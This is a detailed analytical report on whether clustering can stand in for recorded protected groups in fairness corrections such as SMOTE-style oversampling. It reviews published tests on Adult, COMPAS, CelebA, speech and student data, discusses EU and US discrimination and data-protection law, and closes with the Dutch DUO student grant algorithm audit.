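Results can also vary considerably between runs. When Seo and colleagues ran GEORGE three times on hair colour, its worst-group accuracy averaged 65.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points. Their own method varied by about 1 point, and its accuracy was stable with four or more clusters. GEORGE was more sensitive to the number of clusters on the digits, where its worst-subclass accuracy was 96.3% with five clusters per class and 90.8% with 100.

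### Which groups do the clusters need to find?

All these methods work best when the model uses the hidden attribute as a shortcut. A network that guesses hair colour from sex must represent sex in its features, and its errors fall mainly on people who don't fit the pattern. Garg and colleagues rely on this in a tree-shaped classifier that repeatedly sends misclassified training images to a "hard" branch. It put 73% of blond men there, but only 47% of the benign skin lesions without a patch. These figures are recall, so a branch that receives most of the blond men could still contain mostly women. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) infers labels for the shortcut from visual concepts. On Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of coloured digits, training with these labels gave higher worst-group accuracy than training with random ones.

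The group that is worse off may not be the right one to balance. Alloula and colleagues mention an X-ray model that diagnosed one sex more accurately than the other, and rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work traced the difference to chest drains and ECG wires. The model used these objects as signs of disease, and they were not equally common in men and women. When researchers balanced the test images for these objects, the model performed equally well on both sexes.

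To study this, Alloula and colleagues built datasets in which a shortcut agreed with the outcome for 95% of one group and 80% of another. In their X-ray version, the groups were the two sexes and the shortcut was a pacemaker. They tested the models on data in which the shortcut did not predict the outcome. The figures below are averages over group DRO and resampling.

| Grouping used in training | Accuracy on the worse-off group |
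|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% |
| The groups themselves | 69.4% |
| Random groups | 69.3% |
| Shortcut and outcome | 77.9% |
| Shortcut and outcome, half the labels noisy | 74.1% |
| Group, shortcut and outcome | 79.2% |

In this experiment, clusters that matched the shortcut would have helped the worse-off sex, even with many mistakes, but clusters that matched sex perfectly would not have. The two sexes were already equal in size, so resampling by sex could not change the mix of people in the data, and the experiment does not show that balancing by sex is useless when one sex is rare. The outcome classes were also equal in size, which may be why random groups brought no benefit here, unlike in the tests by Zhang and Chunara.

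Clusters can also expose a model's failures without matching demographic groups. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) clustered chest X-rays and skin lesions using CLIP or similar embeddings together with the model's predictions, but not the true diagnoses. Some of the 15 X-ray clusters had accuracy below 60%, although most were around 90%. Dividing patients by recorded attributes such as sex and age revealed no group with accuracy that low. Part of this gap is expected, because the lowest of 15 figures tends to be lower than the lower of two, and because the clusters were based partly on the model's predictions. In the skin data, for example, one cluster had 721 benign lesions, 17 malignant ones and an accuracy of 5%, so it consisted almost entirely of benign lesions that the model had classified as malignant.

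The clusters did not match sex, age or ethnicity in the X-rays. In the skin images they matched the colour and size of the lesions well, but not the patients' sex.

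## Does the method make models fairer in tests?

Published tests do not show that balancing pseudo-groups reliably makes models fairer. Two teams independent of KSMOTE's inventors tested it, and both found wider gaps between men and women on the Adult data. On other datasets, their results ranged from slightly worse to apparently much better. The clusters may not be the only cause of these mixed results, because oversampling has limits even when a developer knows everyone's group.

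### Oversampling with recorded groups

Fair-SMOTE, which balances outcomes and recorded groups together, can nearly close the equal opportunity gap. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* reports these results for men and women in Adult, with gaps in percentage points:

| Learning algorithm | Gap, no correction | Gap, SMOTE | Gap, Fair-SMOTE | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, Fair-SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
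| Logistic regression | 24 | 37 | 2 | 83% | 73% |
| Random forest | 17 | 16 | 4 | 83% | 78% |
| Support vector machine | 24 | 52 | 2 | 82% | 76% |

The fall in accuracy makes the correction look worse than it is, because about 76% of the people in Adult are low earners. A program that labelled everyone a low earner would be more accurate than the corrected logistic regression, but it would never find a high earner. Before correction, logistic regression found 42% of high earners and mislabelled 7% of low earners. Afterwards it found 71% and mislabelled 25%, so its average accuracy across the two classes rose from 67.5% to 73%.

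On COMPAS, the loss of accuracy depended on the algorithm. With random forests, the equal opportunity gap by race fell from 17 points to 3, and accuracy fell from 66% to 65%. With logistic regression, the gap fell from 11 points to 5, but accuracy fell from 64% to 55%.

These gains may have a cause other than oversampling. Fair-SMOTE also trains a model on the enlarged data, switches each person's recorded sex or race, and deletes everyone whose prediction changes. When sex was switched in the original Adult data, the prediction changed for 11% of people. The paper describes these people's labels as biased, but the check never uses the labels, so it may mainly remove people close to the model's decision boundary. A developer without group data cannot carry out Fair-SMOTE's oversampling or this check.

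Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Clifton, in *On Improving Fairness of AI Models with Synthetic Minority Oversampling Techniques*, try to explain why such methods work. When the majority group is also the advantaged one, they add synthetic members of the disadvantaged group who have the favourable outcome. They argue that these records make the two groups more alike, and that a model cannot treat two similar groups very differently. For groups $A$ and $B$, they limit the demographic parity gap as follows:

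$$\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid A)-P(\hat Y=1\mid B)\big|\ \le\ \tfrac12\,\hat d+2\sqrt{\frac{v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}} .$$

The term $\tfrac12\hat d$ is the largest difference in positive rates that any model of the chosen type could produce between samples of $m$ people from each group. The VC dimension $v$ measures how flexible that type of model is, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails.

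The square-root term can be large. For a linear model with 14 numerical features, $v$ is 15. With 10,000 people from each group and $\delta$ at 5%, the term is about 25 percentage points, so the bound allows a wide gap even if the two samples look identical. With a million people per group, the term falls to about 3 points.

The argument that the groups become more alike also relies on a questionable assumption. Zhou and colleagues measure similarity by how often a person's nearest neighbours belong to the same group. In their proof, they assume that a synthetic record will tend to have neighbours from the advantaged group, because that group dominates the favourable outcome. But SMOTE places each synthetic record between two members of the disadvantaged group. If it makes 54 records from six people, as in the lender's second cluster, many of a record's neighbours may be other synthetic records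 made from the same six people.

The synthetic records can shrink $\hat d$ only on the enlarged training data. They do not change the difference between real applicants from the two groups, so a small gap on the enlarged data does not guarantee a small gap once the model is in use.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested their oversampling method on five datasets with four learning algorithms. On the Adult dataset, it left the least bias overall among the methods they compared and largely preserved accuracy. It did worse on a bank's marketing data, where customers under 25 were the disadvantaged group and made up less than 3% of the total. With support vector machines and neural networks, no method they tried on that data made much difference to fairness without a significant loss of accuracy, although oversampling might seem most useful when groups are so imbalanced. On medical data, a support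 vector machine trained with the synthetic records gave nearly everyone in both groups the unfavourable prediction.

### Image classifiers and levelling down

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, point out that a large neural network makes almost no errors on its training images for any group. The gap between groups appears on new images, so a method that only evens out training errors has almost nothing to correct.

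On average over 13 tasks on CelebA, every existing fairness method tested, including ordinary oversampling by recorded sex, lowered accuracy for the sex on which the network already did worse. The usual fairness measures still improved, because accuracy for the better-off sex fell further. Lawyers and philosophers call this levelling down. A narrower gap is therefore an improvement only if the worse-off group also gets better predictions.

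The large gains that Seo and colleagues reported on CelebA do not contradict this, because they measured something different. They scored the combination of sex and outcome with the worst results, such as blond men, whereas the scores for these 13 tasks are based on comparing one sex as a whole with the other.

Zietlow and colleagues propose generalised SMOTE, which creates new face images. An image generator represents each photograph as a list of numbers. The method blends the lists of several similar photographs, and the generator turns the blend into a picture. They applied the method both to all groups alike and to whichever group currently had the lowest accuracy. The table shows averages over 32 tasks with 10,000 training photographs.

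| Groups | Synthetic faces | Worst-group accuracy | Equal opportunity gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | None | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| Sex | For all groups | 85.9% | 24.7 points |
| Sex | Aimed at the worst group | 85.9% | 25.0 points |
| Sex and outcome | None | 62.2% | 19.4 points |
| Sex and outcome | For all groups | 63.5% | 19.1 points |
| Sex and outcome | Aimed at the worst group | 64.4% | 13.3 points |

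When the researchers grouped people only by sex, accuracy rose slightly for the worse-off sex, but the equal opportunity gap widened slightly. The gap narrowed substantially only when they also grouped people by outcome and added the new faces to the worst-performing combination of sex and outcome. With about 160,000 training photographs, this version reduced the gap from 22.0 points to 12.3 and raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

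If the clusters matched sex perfectly, a developer would be in the situation shown in the table's first three rows. To get the better result, the developer would also have to use the outcome and find the worst combination. Zietlow and colleagues found it using a separate set of photographs in which everyone's sex was recorded.

### Biased labels and uninformative features

A result from Zhou and colleagues seems to conflict with the point that oversampling does not repair biased labels. They relabeled half the high-earning women in the Adult training data as low earners. Logistic regression then had an equal opportunity gap of 67 points on the test data. Oversampling reduced the gap to 3 points, and average accuracy across the two classes fell only from 73.7% to 72.4%.

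Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 women repaid their loans, but a clerk recorded half of the 40 as defaulters. The file then lists 20 repayers and 80 defaulters. If 40% of the men repaid, the lender can match that rate by adding 33 copies of the women recorded as repayers, for a total of 53 repayers among 133 women. The 20 false defaults are still in the file, but the extra repayers offset their effect on the women's repayment rate.

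The correction depends on three conditions:

- The errors are random, as they were in the experiment, so the remaining repayers resemble the mislabelled ones. If the clerk had mislabelled every woman with an irregular income who repaid, the lender would have no correct example of such a woman to copy.
- The men's repayment rate is the right target for women. If women's true rate were lower, matching the men's rate would teach the model to overestimate their repayments.
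- The lender knows who is a woman. In a cluster of men and women, copying the recorded repayers would copy both sexes and leave most of the difference between them in place.

Adding copies cannot make up for uninformative features. The bound that Zhou and colleagues use for the difference between two groups' error rates has an extra term, $\lambda$, which is the sum of the two groups' error rates under the single model that makes this sum smallest. In the earlier example with steady income as the only feature, the divergence between the two groups' features is zero. But the best model is wrong for 10% of group A and 40% of group B, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. The bound therefore still allows a difference of 50 percentage points, while the actual difference is 30.

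### Independent tests of KSMOTE

The two tests come from Zhao and colleagues, whose results date from 2021, and from Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*. Both teams report using the code that KSMOTE's inventors provided. Zhao's team averaged its results over five runs, and Kenfack's team over seven. Each cell shows the result for an ordinary model, then for KSMOTE. The gaps are in percentage points, between races for COMPAS and between sexes for the other datasets.

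| Data | Test | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Zhao and colleagues | 85.6% → 56.0% | 8.9 → 12.0 | 4.6 → 14.1 |
| Adult | Kenfack and colleagues, logistic regression | 85.1% → 81.4% | 17.1 → 30.2 | 8.8 → 16.0 |
| Adult | Kenfack and colleagues, neural network | 85.3% → 81.4% | 18.3 → 20.1 | 10.0 → 12.0 |
| COMPAS | Zhao and colleagues | 68.1% → 60.1% | 17.1 → 15.1 | 24.2 → 20.3 |
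| COMPAS | Kenfack and colleagues | 68.1% → 67.0% | 28.5 → 28.6 | 32.5 → 32.1 |
| LSAC | Zhao and colleagues | 80.5% → 72.2% | 1.6 → 1.2 | 4.2 → 2.8 |
| LSAC | Kenfack and colleagues | 79.3% → 65.5% | 1.4 → 2.2 | 0.5 → 3.0 |
| CelebA | Kenfack and colleagues | 80.3% → 77.3% | 17.6 → 2.0 | 18.3 → 11.0 |

KSMOTE lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons. In all three comparisons on Adult, it also widened both fairness gaps, though the neural network's demographic parity gap rose by 1.8 points, less than the run-to-run spread of 5.5 points.

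The 56% accuracy that Zhao and colleagues report on Adult is probably not typical. Labelling everyone a low earner would score 20 points higher, and Kenfack and colleagues got 81% on the same dataset. The teams presumably used different settings or prepared the data differently. Zhao's comparison may also mix two changes, as the SynthFair comparison did, because the ordinary model was the team's own neural network, while KSMOTE ran on its inventors' code. Kenfack's team used logistic regression for every method in its main tests, so the 13-point rise it found in the demographic parity gap on Adult is better evidence of harm.

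That rise resembles the effect of class balancing. In *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, SMOTE widened logistic regression's demographic parity gap on Adult from 21 points to 33. Balancing classes tends to widen gaps when the positive outcome is rare, as it is in Adult. The classes in COMPAS are already nearly equal, so balancing them should have little effect, and Kenfack and colleagues found almost no change there. KSMOTE may therefore have acted mainly as a class-balancing method, with clusters that had little to do with sex or race. Neither team tested this explanation by comparing KSMOTE with plain class balancing or with random clusters.

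The most encouraging result came from CelebA, where the task was to predict whether a face is labelled attractive from its other recorded attributes, such as hair and facial features. People with similar attributes in this dataset are usually of the same sex, and Kenfack and colleagues could infer sex from a person's nearest neighbours with 95% accuracy. The k-means clusters therefore probably matched sex better than in most datasets, which may explain the narrower gaps.

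But the size of the improvement on CelebA is doubtful. The average demographic parity gap was 2.0 points, with a reported spread of 6.7. A gap cannot be negative, and if seven such numbers average 2.0, their standard deviation cannot exceed $2.0\times\sqrt7$, or about 5.3. Zhao's demographic parity result for LSAC has the same problem: the reported spread is 4.1 points, but the maximum for five runs is about 2.7. The figures may contain misprints, or the teams may have averaged signed differences, so that a run favouring men cancelled a run favouring women. In that case, the typical gap was larger than the reported average.

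The evidence for gains on COMPAS and LSAC is weak for other reasons. In Zhao's COMPAS test, the gaps narrowed by about as much as they varied between runs, and accuracy fell by 8 points, so levelling down may explain the change. On LSAC, the ordinary model's gaps were already small, and the two teams studied different people. Zhao's file has 65,307 records from the 2005 to 2007 admission cycles, while Kenfack's has 20,798 and appears to be the older 1991 survey.

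The teams also measured the gaps differently. Zhao's team compared the groups' average predicted probabilities, and Kenfack's team compared yes-or-no decisions. The gaps for KSMOTE and the ordinary model are therefore comparable within a row, but gap sizes are not comparable between teams.

Both teams were comparing KSMOTE with their own methods, which may have affected how carefully they tuned it. Zhao's method, FairRF, penalises correlation between the model's predictions and features related to the protected attribute. In Zhao's test on COMPAS, FairRF reduced the equal opportunity gap from 24.2 points to 16.6. When Kenfack's team ran it on COMPAS, the gap fell only from 32.5 to 31.9. KSMOTE might likewise do better when its inventors test it than when a rival team does.

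These tests are enough to reject a general claim that KSMOTE makes models fairer. They do not show why it fails, because neither team reports how many men and women were in each cluster. In Adult, the clusters may have matched the groups poorly, or the method may have balanced the wrong quantity. In Kenfack's tests, training a model with a fairness constraint on recorded sex nearly removed the gap in Adult. That model had a demographic parity gap of 0.5 points and an accuracy of 82.9%, so it was both fairer and more accurate than KSMOTE.

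### Voice clusters in speech recognition

Speech recognition is a promising setting for pseudo-groups because a voice recording carries information about sex, age and accent. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) at Amazon used clusters to look for speakers whose speech the company's voice assistant recognised poorly. They computed an embedding of each person's voice from the word that wakes the device, then sorted the speakers into 50 clusters with k-means. They ranked the clusters by the recogniser's average confidence score for its transcripts and took the lowest 10%. The word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per word spoken, was about 65% higher for these speakers than for everyone else.

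Dheram and colleagues also tried grouping speakers by postcode. They picked 431 US postcodes in which at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category, choosing the category with the largest gap in confidence. The error rate there was 41.7% higher than elsewhere. The gap was larger for the voice clusters, which covered 10% of speakers, compared with 0.8% for the postcodes. But the two results come from different datasets, and the team did not analyse who was in the clusters. Some of the worst clusters might consist of people with a particular accent, or of people who mumble.

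Amazon's oversampling test used the postcodes, not the voice clusters. The team raised the 431 postcodes' share of training speech from 0.8% to 9%, using transcripts from a stronger recogniser. The model's gap in error rates fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Errors fell by 5% for speakers in those postcodes and rose by 1.6% for everyone else. If the other speakers' error rate had stayed the same, the gap would have been about 48.5%, so nearly a quarter of the narrowing came from the increase in their errors.

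The postcodes were a rough proxy. When the team trained a classifier to recognise how speakers from these postcodes sound, it assigned only 40% of the extra recordings to that group with high confidence. Most of the added speech may have come from people who sounded like the majority, yet the gap still narrowed, which is some evidence that a proxy with low precision can help. However, the team measured the gap between postcodes, so the result does not show whether errors fell for the census group used to define them.

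Dheram and colleagues also found that human transcribers disagreed more often on recordings from the 431 postcodes and the worst voice clusters, so more data may not be enough. Three people independently transcribed each test recording. All three disagreed on 26.2% of recordings from the 431 postcodes, compared with 16.9% elsewhere, and on 16.7% of recordings in the worst voice clusters, compared with 11.8% in the rest. If human transcripts used for training have the same pattern, oversampling these speakers also multiplies transcription errors.

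In *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition Through Unsupervised Clustering*, Veliche and Fung (2023) at Meta also made 50 voice clusters, using segments of public Facebook videos. They gave the recogniser each segment's cluster number as an extra input during training, rather than balancing the clusters, and replaced the number with "unknown" 10% of the time. After training, the recogniser always receives "unknown", so nobody has to analyse a new speaker's voice to assign a cluster.

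Word error rates fell for every group measured, but the gaps between groups did not consistently shrink. The table covers voice-command recordings and a separate set of conversations.

| Speakers | Error rate, ordinary model | Error rate, with clusters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice commands, Black | 8.65% | 8.31% | |
| Voice commands, white | 6.15% | 5.79% | 2.50 → 2.52 points |
| Voice commands, men | 8.45% | 8.21% | |
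| Voice commands, women | 6.42% | 6.02% | 2.03 → 2.19 points |
| Conversations, men | 17.54% | 15.58% | |
| Conversations, women | 10.94% | 10.75% | 6.60 → 4.83 points |

In the conversations, the gap between men and women narrowed because men's error rate fell much more than women's. With voice commands, women gained slightly more than men, even though the recogniser already made fewer errors on their speech. The error rate for speakers who identified as South Asian barely changed, at 8.62% instead of 8.66%. These results are good if the aim is to lower everyone's error rate, but mixed if the aim is equal performance.

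Veliche and Fung also plotted some of the voice data by self-reported characteristics. Men and women formed the most distinct groups. Non-native speakers were fairly distinct from native speakers from outside the US, but accents within the US overlapped, and the plots for age and ethnicity were less clear. Balancing voice clusters would therefore be more likely to change the mix of sexes than the mix of ethnic groups. Zhang and Chunara found a similar pattern in photographs of faces.

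### Clusters of student behaviour

The most favourable direct comparison between clusters and recorded groups comes from education. *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How* (2023) tested models that identify students who need help, using two datasets. One covers 264 middle-school pupils who played a game about the strengths of tug-of-war teams. The other covers 191 university students in a linear algebra course who studied online before each class. Earlier research had clustered the students by behaviour, such as how systematically a pupil experimented or how regularly a student worked.

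The researchers compared oversampling these clusters with oversampling combinations of recorded attributes. The table shows the difference between groups in the share of struggling students the model missed, which equals the equal opportunity gap. For recorded attributes, it shows the combination that worked best overall.

| Students | Compared by | No oversampling | Recorded attributes | Behaviour clusters |
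|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Gender | 17 points | 8 points | 9 points |
| Game | School | 16 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| Course | Gender | 13 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| Course | Country of diploma | 16 points | 2 points | 9 points |

Oversampling by behaviour cluster narrowed all four gaps without a significant loss of predictive performance. Unequal group sizes do not fully explain the gaps. In the game data, boys and girls were almost equally common, as were pupils from the two schools, yet the model missed 70% of the struggling boys and 53% of the struggling girls. The researchers suggest that the model needs enough examples of each kind of behaviour, and that demographic attributes are only a rough guide to whether it has them. The course data give this view some support, since oversampling by gender alone reduced the gender gap from 13 points to 7 but increased the gap by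 country from 16 points to 26.

But the researchers used group labels to choose which result to report. They tried several ways of oversampling, calculated the gap each one left between the real groups, and reported the smallest. Picking the smallest of several noisy gaps makes any method look better than it is. A school that had not recorded gender could not have made this choice, so the average result over all the variants would have been more relevant to it.

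The tests also include very few students. About 80 of the 191 course students failed, and 35% of the class were women, so the data probably include about 28 women who failed. The researchers split the students into ten parts and tested on one part at a time, which leaves about three of these women per test. Missing one more of them changes the share missed in that test by roughly 33 percentage points. This share had a standard deviation of 38 points across the ten tests, so both the original gender gap of 13 points and its fall to 1 point could easily be due to chance.

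The behaviour clusters did not improve every measure either. In the course data, the gap between men and women grew significantly for false positives, which are students the model flagged who did not need help. The researchers accepted this because they considered offering unnecessary help less harmful than missing a student who needed it. A lender might reasonably judge the two errors differently, since a false positive in lending is a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

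## Can clusters stand in for the groups the law protects?

Discrimination law protects people on named grounds. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ones in EU law as race and ethnicity, sex and gender, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation, nationality, and marital or family status. A pupil who complains of sex discrimination will ask how the model treated girls and boys. Figures for a behaviour cluster such as "systematic experimenters" do not show this, even though such clusters may be a better guide to how pupils learn than sex is.

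In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has a different list. It covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, as reproduced in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026). ECOA also protects applicants who have income from public assistance or have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. It doesn't mention disability. A lender with the same applicants would therefore have to compare different groups under the two laws, but k-means would produce the same clusters under both.

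Statutes, history and what people say about themselves determine the boundaries of protected groups. The Americans with Disabilities Act, for example, can cover someone whom an employer merely regards as disabled. Race usually depends on how people identify themselves, and the categories change over time and between countries. Wang and colleagues note that *Gender Shades*, a study of facial analysis software, avoided race labels partly for this reason. Statistics Netherlands counts a student as having a non-European migration background if the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

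A cluster's boundary depends only on the distances between records. If two students have the same recorded age, course and distance from home, the distance between their records is zero, so k-means puts them in the same cluster even if only one of them has a parent born in Morocco.

### What a claim or an audit compares

EU law treats a neutral rule as indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Holstege and colleagues cite a Spanish pension case from 2012. The Court of Justice of the EU found that less favourable treatment of part-time workers discriminated indirectly against women, because more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women. A cluster of part-time workers might have drawn attention to the pension rule, but the claim depended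 on the share of women among them.

The US counterpart is disparate impact, which means a disproportionate effect on a protected group without a legitimate reason. Knappenberger (2026), in the Courthouse News report *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the traditional steps in an employment case. The worker first shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer must then show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. A worker cannot complete the first step with cluster results alone, nor can an employer rebut it by showing equal results across clusters.

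New York City's Local Law 144 shows how specific the required groups can be. Since 2023, employers that use automated hiring tools have needed an independent bias audit. The audit must compare candidates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, using categories from a workforce report that employers file with the federal government. For a tool that selects or rejects candidates, the auditor calculates each category's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any category.

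Suppose a hiring tool had the same results as the model in the earlier example with aligned clusters. It would select half of each cluster, so the impact ratio between clusters would be 1. But it would select 55% of group A and 30% of group B, so the ratio between the real groups would be 30/55, or about 0.55. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

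### What EU law allows developers to record

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. These include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, as Holstege and colleagues point out. A European lender that wants to record applicants' sex or age must follow the ordinary data protection rules but needs no exception to Article 9. This weakens the case for pseudo-groups in the EU, because in the tests on faces and voices, clusters matched sex much better than race or ethnicity, which are harder for the lender to collect.

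Developers can now use a wider exception to process data on ethnicity. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, originally let providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. A provider is an organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which extends to organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as to providers and users of other AI systems. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026.

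Processing the data must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must pseudonymise them, control who can see them and keep them from other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also show that it could not correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, and record the reasons.

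Under the requirement to consider other data, a regulator could ask why a lender needs its applicants' ethnicity when it could balance clusters instead. The lender could reply that KSMOTE widened the gaps between men and women in every independent comparison on the Adult dataset, and that clusters usually match ethnicity less closely than they match sex. The poor record of pseudo-groups may therefore help a developer justify using real group data.

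Article 4a permits the use of ethnicity data, but the data may still be missing because applicants can refuse to state their ethnicity, and old loan files will still lack it. The wider exception also creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have that duty under the AI Act, but the 2026 regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

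The GDPR may also change. A separate package of amendments would add an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets (ZTFR, *The Digital Omnibus and AI*). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and still have to negotiate the final text (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A developer cannot rely on the proposed exception until that process ends.

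### The US retreat from disparate impact

US federal agencies have moved away from disparate impact since April 2025, when an executive order made it federal policy to eliminate its use as far as possible. The main change for lenders is the CFPB's rule, effective 21 July 2026, which provides that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The regulation implementing ECOA had recognised an "effects test" since 1977, based on congressional reports from the 1970s. The CFPB now argues that the Act has no language about effects, unlike the statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed such claims.

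NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

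The rule also leaves in place the Fair Housing Act and state laws that recognise disparate impact, such as New Jersey's. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, so Consumer Finance Monitor, in *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), warns that many mortgage lenders still face them. It expects the rule to matter most for credit cards, personal loans and most car loans.

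Employment law is in a similar position. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger, the department believes liability should cover only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". By October, the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the department's opinion cannot overrule the Supreme Court, which accepted disparate-impact claims in 1971, or repeal the 1991 statute in which Congress confirmed them. Workers can still bring such claims themselves.

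The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August.

A US company that makes personal loans therefore has less reason to fear a federal investigation of gaps between groups than it did in 2024. That doesn't make clusters more relevant in law, because a claim of intentional discrimination, which all these agencies still accept, also has to name a ground such as race or sex.

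### When a cluster tracks ethnicity closely

A cluster that matches an ethnic group well is more useful for balancing, but it also raises legal questions that a poor match does not. In the EU, the cluster number might count as sensitive data. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data that reveal sexual orientation indirectly, such as the name of a person's partner. If 98% of a cluster belonged to one ethnic group, its number would reveal a member's ethnicity about as reliably. At 41%, the inference would be wrong more often than not. It is unclear how close a match the courts would require for Article 9 to apply, and a lender without ethnicity data couldn't tell how closely its clusters matched.

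In the US, lenders that adopt neutral criteria as proxies for protected characteristics still risk a claim of intentional discrimination under ECOA, as Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes in its account of the CFPB rule. Pseudo-groups could create this risk because their developers hope the clusters will be proxies for race or sex. A lender could argue that it uses the clusters only to prepare the training data and scores every applicant with the same model. That defence is weaker if the lender trains a separate model for each cluster, because the cluster then affects how it scores an applicant.

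The agencies' current reasoning adds to the risk. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the commission argues disparate-impact claims effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. An official who takes that view might also object to a lender that balances its data to change outcomes by race. The lender could reply that its clusters do not follow race, but then it would have little reason to expect them to reduce racial gaps.

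### The Dutch student grant audit

Real discrimination can show up in clusters, as an audit of the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) demonstrates. DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used an algorithm to select students whose living arrangements it might investigate. The algorithm did not use machine learning. It calculated a score mainly from the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address:

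$$\text{score}=R_1\times(R_2+R_3).$$

The factor $R_1$ ranged from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education. $R_2$ was higher for students who lived near their parents, and generally higher for younger students. $R_3$ was a correction based on the student's age at registration. With no correction, a 19-year-old who lived 5 to 10 kilometres from their parents had an $R_2$ of 65, which gave a score of 78 in the lowest vocational courses and 52 at university. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

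None of these characteristics refers to ethnicity, but the checks fell disproportionately on students with a non-European migration background. The algorithm scored more than 350,000 students before it became public. In 2024, the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced 61 million euros in compensation.

The organisation Algorithm Audit had first examined the algorithm with group statistics from Statistics Netherlands. Holstege and colleagues then tested whether clustering could have found the problem without them. Unlike k-means, their method takes some account of how the algorithm treats people:

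1. Put all students in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster in which the outcome of interest, here the high-risk flag, varies most. For a yes-or-no flag, this is the cluster with a share closest to 50%.
3. Split it in two with k-modes, a version of k-means for categories. The centre of a cluster is the commonest value of each feature, and distance is the number of features on which a record differs from the centre.
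4. Keep the split if both parts are large enough and at least one has an average flag rate no lower than the original cluster's. Repeat until no more splits are possible.

Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering is less "bias-aware" than its name suggests. The flag determines which cluster to split, but k-modes divides that cluster by the features alone. Two parts of a cluster cannot both have an average below that of the whole, so the test of the average in step 4 has no effect, and only the minimum size can block a split.

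The main analysis used data from 2014, the last year in which students at every level could receive the grant. The researchers left out 34,050 students without a risk score, often because DUO did not know how far away their parents lived. The method divided the remaining 214,599 students into three clusters.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
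| Flagged as high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Non-European migration background (estimate) | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Typical members | University students who live far from their parents | Students in higher professional education | Vocational students who live near their parents |

The researchers formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences between them on the rest. If they had used the same students for both, they could have mistaken chance differences for bias. Among the 42,920 students in the test set, the algorithm flagged 49% of those in cluster 3 and 14% of everyone else. A repeat on 2019 data gave two clusters. In one, the algorithm flagged 17% of students, and an estimated 14% of the cluster had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 46% and 36%.

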